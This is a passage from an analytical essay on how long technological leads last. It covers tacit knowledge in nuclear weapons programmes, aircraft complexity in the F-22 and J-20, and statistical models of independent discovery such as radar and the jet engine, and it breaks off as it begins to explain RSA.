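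The more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly efficient weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons leave more room for error, so the interviews are good evidence about what it takes to maintain an advanced arsenal but weaker evidence about what a country needs for its first bomb.

### Programmes that had drawings or staff to learn from

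The founders of Los Alamos thought designing the bomb would be fairly easy. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but most of the unexpected work was practical engineering. Even the physics required intuition. The laboratory's physicists made slow progress on one problem because their approach was too mathematical, and they got most of the intuition they lacked from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist. MacKenzie concedes that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge, which is easier to pass on, from other fields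 such as metallurgy.

The Soviet Union set out to copy the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs's papers. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons centre. An official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. He had an obvious interest in playing down the value of espionage, and his team may have repeated some of the work just to check that the papers were genuine.

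Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the work done there. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make some of the parts. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research centre, including work on reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

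The British bomb also ended up different from the American one, partly because the British deliberately changed the design for safety. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon, as the Americans had done.

The table shows how long five programmes took, using MacKenzie's dates. He counts the Soviet programme from 1945, when it became an all-out effort.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with design from an earlier programme |
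|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen drawing and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet data |

Every later programme took longer than the first. If documents were enough, the Soviet Union and Britain should have been faster than the United States. But we cannot tell from the table how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because the figures include the time spent making fissile material, which was the larger job, and the later programmes had fewer resources. Britain's bomb-makers, for example, had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff.

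Livermore is a better test in this respect, because its staff could use American fissile material and read the files at Los Alamos. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with a core of about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, few of whom had designed a nuclear weapon before. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

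However, Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. Its first two bombs used a novel material, so the files could not have contained everything its designers needed to know. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, although most of those countries had much less information. Livermore's failures are therefore better evidence that inexperienced designers should avoid new designs than that they cannot reproduce existing ones.

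According to American officials, the bomb design that China gave Pakistan had already worked in a test. Pakistan still took several years to master one essential part of it. MacKenzie quotes one official as explaining that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". This may be the clearest case of a country being slow to copy a proven design, but the evidence comes from officials and news reports, and Pakistan's programme was secret.

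### Reasons to expect know-how to matter less

The Nth Country Experiment is probably the best-known evidence against the uninvention argument. In 1964, Livermore asked young physicists with doctorates but no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear weapon using only public information, to test whether a few capable physicists in a country without nuclear weapons could do it. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. Undergraduates have reportedly drafted roughly workable designs from public documents too.

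The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design protects very little. But the physicists never had to build their bomb. To find out how an experiment would turn out, they described it to experienced weapons staff, who sent back a realistic result, so they avoided the practical work that had taken up so many people at Los Alamos.

Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, have a similar history. In the 1930s a physicist in Washington wanted to make sure his cyclotron would work, so he hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the machine. Today companies can buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use.

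Something similar has happened with bomb-making. By 1995 anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and many of the specialised machines that early programmes had to build themselves were on sale.

Iraq bought equipment from companies in several Western countries and obtained computer programs useful for weapons design, but after about fifteen years of work it still had no final design when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. MacKenzie cites a judgement that the programme's great weakness was its shortage of skilled people. This shortage probably explains part of the delay, but Iraq had also failed to make enough fissile material, and an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its easiest route to plutonium.

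Later programmes also know that a bomb is possible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was worth an effort on the American scale. Afterwards the Soviet Union could concentrate on one design that had already worked. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country smaller than a superpower could build a bomb.

This may have helped even more with the hydrogen bomb. The United States took just over seven years to get from its first fission bomb to a two-stage hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries that followed, only France, at eight and a half years, was slower. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident that calculation could predict how the second stage would behave. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter less once a country has a working fission bomb.

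Other industries teach some of the same skills. A country with nuclear power stations has people who can handle nuclear materials, and makers of conventional weapons understand explosives. Scientists can also learn abroad. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but often sent their own first generation of scientists to foreign laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Most of the training South Africans received abroad was in peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but it still helped their country build a bomb.

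A simpler bomb might need less skill still. MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly studied large programmes to build modern arsenals. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they concede that people prepared to take short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly. They think South Africa did this to some extent. But by MacKenzie's dates, South Africa took eight years to build its first weapon, including the time spent making the material for it.

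### Can a country forget what it knew?

In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust computer calculations too much, particularly after some senior staff left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. This serious mistake had gone unnoticed even though three years was hardly long enough for the skills to die out.

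After a long break in production, the United States had trouble making Fogbank, the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. It had stopped making the material around the end of the 1980s, and about a decade later it needed more to refurbish old weapons. By then nearly all the people who knew how to make it had retired or left, and they had kept few records. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported that the problems had delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

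Engineers eventually found that the original Fogbank had depended on an impurity that the modern process removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could have kept making Fogbank without being able to tell their successors why it worked. The engineers could write down the cause once they understood it.

Know-how about testing has also faded. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and since 1993 a presidential directive has required it to be ready to test again within two to three years. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, cites doubts raised in a 2021 study that it could meet this deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired senior official at Los Alamos thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

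This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, although official American estimates of the time needed to prepare a nuclear test are fairly short. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated six to ten months for a simple test and five years for one that would develop a new capability. If those estimates are roughly right, a country that keeps its weapons laboratories does not have to start from nothing after 25 years without a test.

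Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke challenge the idea that weapons knowledge simply fades once testing stops. In a 2012 study that Ritchie discusses, they describe how the American laboratories repaired a system in crisis. The government spent heavily on new facilities and reorganised the laboratories so that simulation and smaller experiments could do much of what tests had done. In this view, weapons knowledge always needs maintenance, and people can find new ways to maintain it.

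This is a good objection to the claim that designers can learn judgement only through nuclear tests, but a weaker one to the uninvention argument as a whole, which is about a world where design stops as well. A disarmed state would have far less reason to pay for such repairs. Also, only another test could show for certain how well simulation has replaced testing, and the mistake discovered after the 1958 pause is a reason for caution.

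Ritchie thinks that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" after disarmament, as the staff, factories and political support behind a weapons programme disappeared. But he accepts that a disarmed state could probably build them again if it were willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost, so uninvention would delay rearmament rather than prevent it.

### How much delay does tacit knowledge add?

How long a lack of design skill delays a country depends on whether it already has fissile material. Los Alamos took about 27 months, from April 1943 to July 1945, to turn a general understanding of the bomb into a working bomb, while other parts of the Manhattan Project made the material. A rival that has to build its own plants to make fissile material can also work on the design in the meantime, so a lack of design skill may add little to its lag. This was probably true of the Soviet Union, whose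 greatest problems were uranium supply and ruined industry.

For a country that already has the fissile material, learning to build a weapon with it could account for most of the delay. Livermore took two and a half years to test a weapon successfully, though it would probably have been quicker with a proven design. Pakistan took several years to master one part of a design that China had already tested. A strong technical team might therefore need two or three years, and a less industrialised country longer. These are rough guesses from very few cases.

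Making the material takes tacit knowledge too, so know-how and material are not entirely separate obstacles. Iran, for example, had everything it needed to make centrifuges, but many of them destroyed themselves, and its engineers did not know why. The cause was a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. Carrigan estimates that finding it probably took Iran weeks of work. Each problem of this kind may be quick to solve, but a programme can have many of them.

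Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a "show stopper". He expects a programme without it to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other countries time to respond. They could use some of that time to disrupt the programme's efforts to learn. After the Cold War the United States paid for projects to stop Russian weapons scientists from leaving to work for other states, but Carrigan reports that the United States did little to monitor who was coming to Russia to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its nuclear reactors.

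## Do complexity and organisation keep leads alive?

A country that can make every part of a weapon may still be unable to build the weapon. It also needs systems integration, which means making many interdependent components work together. This is hard because much of the skill is tacit knowledge and because a change that improves one part can ruin another. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, give an example in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. Lockheed engineers added radar-absorbing material to the American U-2 spy plane to make it harder to detect. The material spoiled the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the pilot died in the first test.

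### How small errors add up

*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models a similar problem in business. The model varies how many choices a company's strategy involves and how much those choices affect each other. It leaves out the usual obstacles to imitation, such as a rival's lack of resources. In the model, complexity alone was enough to protect a successful company, because small errors in copying its whole strategy made an imitator perform much worse.

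A simple calculation, separate from Rivkin's model, illustrates the problem. If a rival copies each of n choices correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of copying each choice correctly | 10 choices | 100 choices | 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

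A rival that copies each choice with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of copying 100 choices without an error, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of copying 1,000 without one.

These odds are too pessimistic for a rival that can test its work. Suppose each round of testing lets the rival fix half of its remaining errors. If it copies 1,000 choices at 99% accuracy, it starts with about ten errors, and after four rounds it more likely than not has none. Complexity would then delay the rival but not stop it. But when parts interact, fixing one error can cause another, so real testing may take many more rounds.

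A rival could also ignore the leader's design and improve its own design one step at a time. In Rivkin's model, such companies soon get stuck on a "local peak", a combination that no single change would improve, although much better combinations exist. For example, the angular shape of the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, hid it from radar but made it impossible to fly without software that constantly adjusted the controls. The software alone would not have hidden an ordinary aircraft, so a designer who changed one thing at a time would probably never have found the combination. Even Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the aircraft would never fly.

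Very high complexity can also make it hard for the leader to repeat its own success. *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin's follow-up, uses a simulation to compare a company doing this with a rival copying it. Both manage easily when the strategy is simple and struggle when it is extremely intricate. The leader's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, provided the leader knows more than the rival about why the original worked. Intel's trouble moving chip processes between its own factories suggests chipmaking is near the intricate end.

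### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years because they have grown more complex. Many scholars believed that copying had become easier. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron had described an "advantage of backwardness" that latecomers gain by using the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes. World trade, instant communication and hacking seemed likely to increase that advantage.

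A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. In the 1940s, Soviet engineers could still copy a whole American bomber, the B-29. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts that could interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but integration work can still grow much faster than the number of parts.

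Software has grown even faster. The F-4, a fighter from 1958, used about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 stealth fighter uses 1.7 million and the newer F-35 uses 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects.

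Gilli and Gilli argue that copying is easier than inventing only if the follower already has the skills and equipment to use what it learns and can acquire the leader's know-how fairly quickly. They think complexity has undermined both conditions.

During the First World War, ordinary industry was good enough to make strategic technology. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. In the Cold War, by contrast, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to copy the propellers.

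Know-how is also harder to transfer when it is spread across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single spy or defector could bring a rival only a small fraction of what it needs. Even a rich ally may gain little from building on a leader's design. Japan based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16 after decades of joint weapons production with the United States, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

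### Germany and the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on two cases. One began in 1906, when Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought. Its main guns were all large, giving it the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it unusually fast. These advances made every existing battleship look obsolete.

Germany was poorly placed to respond because it had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its naval leaders made matters worse. They had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but German shipyards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support for his naval plans, and he obstructed German research on turbines. Until 1910 the navy designed its gun-aiming equipment for ranges of about 6,000 yards, although the battles of the First World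 War were fought at 12,000 yards or more.

Germany nevertheless matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. Tirpitz got a British company to open a turbine factory in Germany, and by 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that was about as effective as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets. Gilli and Gilli infer from this that the fleets' technology was about equal, though hit rates also depend on training and visibility.

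### China and the F-22

The F-22 entered service in 2005, and its Chinese rival, the J-20, followed 12 years later. China's defence spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's had only doubled between 1890 and 1916, so a lack of money doesn't explain the delay.

China also had more access to foreign technology. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained the F-117 that Serbian forces had shot down in 1999, and it had Russian and Israeli help with earlier fighters. But the J-20 first flew in January 2011, according to National Security Journal, so data stolen in 2011, and perhaps in 2009, probably came too late to change its basic design. This weakens the hacking as evidence against the value of espionage.

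The table uses the dates and prices that Gilli and Gilli give.

| | F-22 | J-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | Mid-1980s | Late 1990s |
| Entered service | 2005 | 2017 |
| Years from start to service | About 20 | About 20 |
| Estimated cost per aircraft | $143 million | $100–120 million |

China took about as long as the United States had, so copying seems to have saved it no time. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved 14% to 20% of the cost, but the prices they cite imply 16% to 30%. Even 30% is a modest saving for an aircraft they consider inferior. However, a price per aircraft may leave out development costs, where a follower could save most.

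The J-20's engines were its greatest weakness. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in one part can affect the whole system. The F-22's engines let it supercruise, or fly faster than sound without using afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The J-20 entered service with weaker engines, and three of the four J-20s that performed at a Chinese air show in November 2018 had Russian engines.

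China had similar trouble with less advanced aircraft. In 2004 it broke off an agreement to build Russia's Su-27 fighter under licence and began making its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engines.

Gilli and Gilli add that the United States would struggle to reproduce its own aircraft. It stopped making F-22s in 2011, and a US Air Force study commissioned in 2017 found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. This is good evidence that a production line is expensive to rebuild, but not that American engineers had forgotten how to make the aircraft.

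### Are the two cases comparable?

Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, objected in The Diplomat that the Dreadnought was an "architectural" innovation, which rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth came from cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern equivalent of the Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those more fully than stealth.

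Gilli and Gilli reply to Farley in the first part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They say that their theory is about change over 150 years, not about differences between innovations of the same period. They also doubt that the Dreadnought and the F-22 belong in different categories. Some of the Dreadnought's technologies were very new, such as turbines, which had reached warships only in the late 1890s. The F-22 improved on existing technologies. The F-117 already looked about the size of a golf ball on radar, and the F-22 reduced that to the size of a metal marble.

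This is a reasonable answer about categories, but the cases also differ in other ways. Farley pointed out that Gilli and Gilli did not consider export controls and patents, and said little about the arms trade. Germany could get a turbine factory from a British company and buy a British rangefinder to test against its own, whereas China could not get an F-22 engine factory from an American company. Some of the extra delay may therefore come from American policy, although China's access to Russian technology partly offsets this.

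The two followers also started with different industrial bases. Germany already had Krupp's steelworks and a chemical industry better than Britain's, while China's aircraft industry was decades behind. According to National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, the split with Moscow cut off China's access to advanced aviation technology after 1960, and until 1977 China made only modest refinements to 1950s Soviet designs. China would therefore have taken longer than Germany to match a rival even if complexity had never increased. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity, export controls and a late start.

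Farley also thought that the spread of many weapons depends on which countries choose to pay for them. He put cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons in this group, but accepted that stealth was probably different. Gilli and Gilli have a strong case on stealth. They note in the second part of their reply that a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962. Yet in 2019, 30 years after the American B-2 stealth bomber first flew, no other country had fielded one like it.

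### China's fighters in 2026

In 2019 Gilli and Gilli could not say when China's new engines would be ready, and they quoted a report that the engines' problems had "no fundamental solution". China has since made a lot of progress on the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20. In March 2023 an official at China's state engine maker said it was ready for mass production, according to Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*. That June a J-20 appeared to fly with two WS-15s, according to Janes' *New CAC J-20 potentially powered by WS-15 engines*, though the images were too poor to confirm it.

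Better evidence came in January 2026, when the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A, an improved version, with exhausts like those of the WS-15. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* notes that the aircraft was in yellow primer, which is typical of production or acceptance flights. These pictures came nearly three years after the official's claim, which is a reason for caution about Chinese announcements. Cheung (2011) had noticed a similar gap with an earlier engine, the WS-10, which was not yet in serial production a few years after China claimed to have mastered its development.

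The WS-15 may be more powerful than the F-22's engine. The VietNamNet report *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* puts its maximum thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the American engine. But Asia Times cites a 2023 estimate of only about 150, and China had not published a figure.

A good engine also needs more than thrust. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* says the J-20A is likely to supercruise, but that questions remain about fuel efficiency, maintenance and especially the time between overhauls. Frequent overhauls were the problem with China's version of the Su-27. 19FortyFive likewise considers the engine gap closed but the new engine's reliability unproven.

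If the WS-15 proves reliable, China will have matched the F-22's engine about 21 years after the F-22 entered service, a longer lag than any in the first section's table. This supports Gilli and Gilli's argument that engines are hard to replicate. EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 "Fat-Neck" Closes Gap with F-35* counts only five countries that have produced engines for combat jets.

But China planned to use interim engines in the J-20 until the WS-15 was ready, because its engine industry was well behind the rest of its aerospace industry, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023). The J-20 has now flown with Russian engines, WS-10s and WS-15s. An aircraft that can take three types of engine is less tightly integrated than the theory might suggest, and a rival can field a weaker version early and improve it in service.

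China has built more than 300 J-20s, far more than the number of F-22s. But the J-20 has never been in combat, and National Security Journal reports that radar can detect it more easily than the F-22 from the side and rear. EurAsian Times says China has also fielded a second fighter of the same generation and is flight-testing two next-generation fighters. CAPSS (2025), an Indian think-tank, expects the Chinese air force to be the first to fly a next-generation fighter, and thinks observers underestimated China's ability to design new aircraft. However, the outside of an aircraft reveals little about its sensors and software, as Gilli and Gilli warned about an earlier Chinese drone.

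Gilli and Gilli were right that copying the F-22 would be slow and save little money. They were too pessimistic about the engine, and they expected American superiority to last longer than now seems likely. They claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. Their theory is hard to test because it can explain both a long American lead and its loss. If China fields the next generation of fighters first, they could attribute this to the experience its engineers gained from the J-20.

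### Having the technology and being able to use it

Gilli and Gilli quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz as one of the scholars who think that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to their article in an exchange in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz's theory is that how readily armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much they must change their organisation to use it. An expensive weapon that requires new skills, careers and ways of fighting should therefore spread more slowly than a cheap one that fits existing habits, even if everyone knows how to build it.

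Aircraft carriers are expensive and disruptive to adopt. A navy needs the ship, aircraft that can land on it, escorts and thousands of trained people, and it has to give aviators money and senior posts that used to go to battleship officers. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan both had carriers by 1922, so they took only about four years to copy the ship. But by 1941 both had stronger carrier forces than Britain. Organisation was probably part of the reason, because the Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars.

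China has faced both organisational and technical difficulties with carriers, and solving one would not solve the other. Its first carrier entered service in 2012, more than 90 years after Britain's, and China had to train people for a kind of flying that its navy had never done. Its carrier fighter, the J-15, is a copy of a Russian design more than 30 years old. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-15's engines are so weak that it can take off from the ship's ramp only with half its fuel or just four missiles.

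The two theories are therefore compatible, since one is mainly about building a weapon and the other about using it. Gilli and Gilli come close to Horowitz's view when they write that a Chinese stealth drone would add little if the ships, aircraft and data centres working with it were poor. But they disputed his theory in an exchange about the spread of suicide bombing, which includes Gilli and Gilli (2015), *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"*. They emphasised tactical incentives, meaning whether a group has any use for the method. The same objection applies to carriers. A country that mainly expects to fight on land has little reason to buy one, so its late adoption is poor evidence that it lacked the money or could not reorganise its navy.

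## Do shared scientific foundations shorten leads?

Scarce materials, missing know-how and complexity all slow down a rival that already knows what it wants to build. Public science should speed a rival up, since both it and the leader can read the same findings. If the leader built its invention on published work, other teams may reach the same invention without stealing or copying anything, and secrecy then protects the leader only until one of them succeeds.

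Sociologists call an invention or discovery a multiple when two or more parties make it independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 multiples and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 multiples, as Merton (1963) reports in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*.

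Merton came to think that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one that more than one scientist makes independently. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* summarises one of his arguments that bears on secrecy. The British scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

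In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) similarly argues that almost all significant new technologies were invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently. He cites a history that credits eight people with developing steamboats. He suggests several causes. A new demand attracts many inventors at once, and a component that suddenly becomes cheap makes the same product possible for all of them. Inventors also build on the same earlier steps, and physics allows only a few designs to work.

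### The trouble with lists

Critics dispute many of the cases. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) argues that Lemley has his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that "simultaneous" inventors did not necessarily invent the same thing, so one could not simply have replaced another. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Ogburn and Thomas's list was heavily criticised for being vague about what counts as the same idea.

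In Lemley's own account, Edison improved a light bulb that others had developed by finding a bamboo filament that worked better. If that filament made the bulb worth buying, the earlier inventors had something similar to Edison's bulb but had not matched it. A government comparing its weapons with a rival's would care about that difference.

Lists of multiples also cannot show how common multiples are because, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, nobody who compiles such a list has counted all the discoveries that only one person made. Relatedly, Merton acknowledged that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

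Independence is also hard to verify, because a scientist may have read about an idea and forgotten it. Merton collected cases of scientists who mistook a forgotten idea for a new one. The physiologist Otto Loewi, for example, woke in the night with the idea that led him to prove that nerves transmit impulses chemically. A former student later reminded him that he had described the basic idea himself 18 years before that night.

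### What chance alone would produce

A simple model shows how many multiples to expect from chance. Suppose that N teams work on an idea and that each has a small probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The average number of successes is then m = Np, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k successes:

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

The probability that nobody finds the idea is e^(−m), and the probability that exactly one team does is m e^(−m). Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share found more than once is therefore:

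(1 − e^(−m) − m e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m))

If m is 1, teams never find 36.8% of the ideas, find another 36.8% once and find the remaining 26.4% more than once. So of the 63.2% of ideas that somebody finds, 42% are found more than once (26.4 / 63.2).

| Average successes per idea (m) | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of found ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
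| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 23% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% | 69% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.3% | 90.8% | 93% |

The model weakens the argument that multiples prove inventions are inevitable. With m = 1, more than 40% of known discoveries would be multiples, yet more than a third of the ideas within reach would go undiscovered.

A leader that wants to keep a secret needs to know the chance that at least one rival succeeds. Let m now stand for the average number of successes among rivals alone. That chance is then 1 − e^(−m), which is 63% for m = 1 and 86% for m = 2. Rivals can raise m by putting more teams on the problem. Merton made this point against governments that wanted to save money by avoiding duplicate research. He warned that if they paid for only one team, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

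The model's assumption that teams succeed independently is unrealistic. A missing instrument can hold all of them back, and several may succeed soon after it becomes available. This would make multiples more common than the model predicts, and the discoveries in each multiple would come closer together in time.

### How often scientists find the same thing

Measured rates are far lower than the lists suggest. Clancy reviews several attempts to count multiples in a whole field:

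- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.
- Biologists who work out the structure of proteins file their models confidentially before publication, so researchers can see who was working on the same protein. Independent teams had overlapped on 2.9% of proteins.
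- The US patent office used to hold a contest when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 contests between 1998 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from a similar period.

In the chance model, a rate of 2.5% corresponds to m = 0.05, so most ideas would have no second discoverer.

Clancy also converts these rates into waiting times. If the chance that someone else discovers an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it in that time falls to 12%, and the median wait is about six and a half years. If the discoverer keeps the idea secret, the median wait is a rough forecast of the replication lag.

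Ten per cent may be more accurate for strategic technologies, because important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy concludes that people often discover an idea independently if they can see beforehand that it will matter. Far fewer people look for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Governments and companies can usually see the value of a better weapon or a more capable AI model, so parallel discoveries should be fairly common in both fields.

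*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) finds multiples more systematically. It uses a program to search for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that both report the same finding. Clancy reports that the program found 10,927 pairs in a large medical database. Paired papers tend to have similar wording and to be published close together, often consecutively in the same issue of a journal. This is better evidence than a historian's judgement that two inventions were alike. But the program can only detect papers that have been cited often enough, so it doesn't show how common multiples are overall.

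Pairs like these also let researchers compare what happens to the same discovery in different places. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from where companies concentrate their research in that field. So even published science may not help a rival that overlooks the places where it is produced.

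### Radar, the jet engine and a secret cipher

Radar sends out radio waves and detects those that an object reflects. Physicists had known since the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves. In 1925 two Americans, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, measured the height of a reflecting layer in the upper atmosphere by sending up short pulses and timing the echoes. Aircraft then became a serious threat to cities, and four countries detected one by radio within about 13 months:

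- Soviet engineers did so near Leningrad in January 1934.
- German engineers did so in October 1934, when an aircraft happened to cross their beam during a test on ships.
- The US Navy's research laboratory did so in December 1934.
- British scientists did so in February 1935, using signals from a BBC transmitter.

France, Italy, the Netherlands and Japan also developed radar before or early in the Second World War. All eight countries worked largely in secret, but secrecy could not prevent others from having the same idea. Of the early tests, only the American one used pulses. The others could detect an aircraft but could not readily measure its distance. Britain and Germany both had pulsed radar working by the end of 1935.

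Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* lists the jet engine as an example. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930, and Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, began work on his own design a few years later. Both had an engine running on a test bench in 1937. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939, and a British one flew less than 21 months later, in May 1941.

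Independence is less certain in this case. The British Air Ministry saw no reason to keep Whittle's patent secret, so German engineers could read it from the early 1930s. Von Ohain said he had developed his idea independently, but historians disagree about when he learned of Whittle's work. A separate team at the German company Junkers designed the engine that powered Germany's first jet fighter in service, using a different type of compressor from von Ohain's.

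Public-key cryptography is the best test of secrecy because its original inventors hid their work completely. In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key in advance. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, but keeps the decryption key private.

The best-known version, RSA, works as follows:

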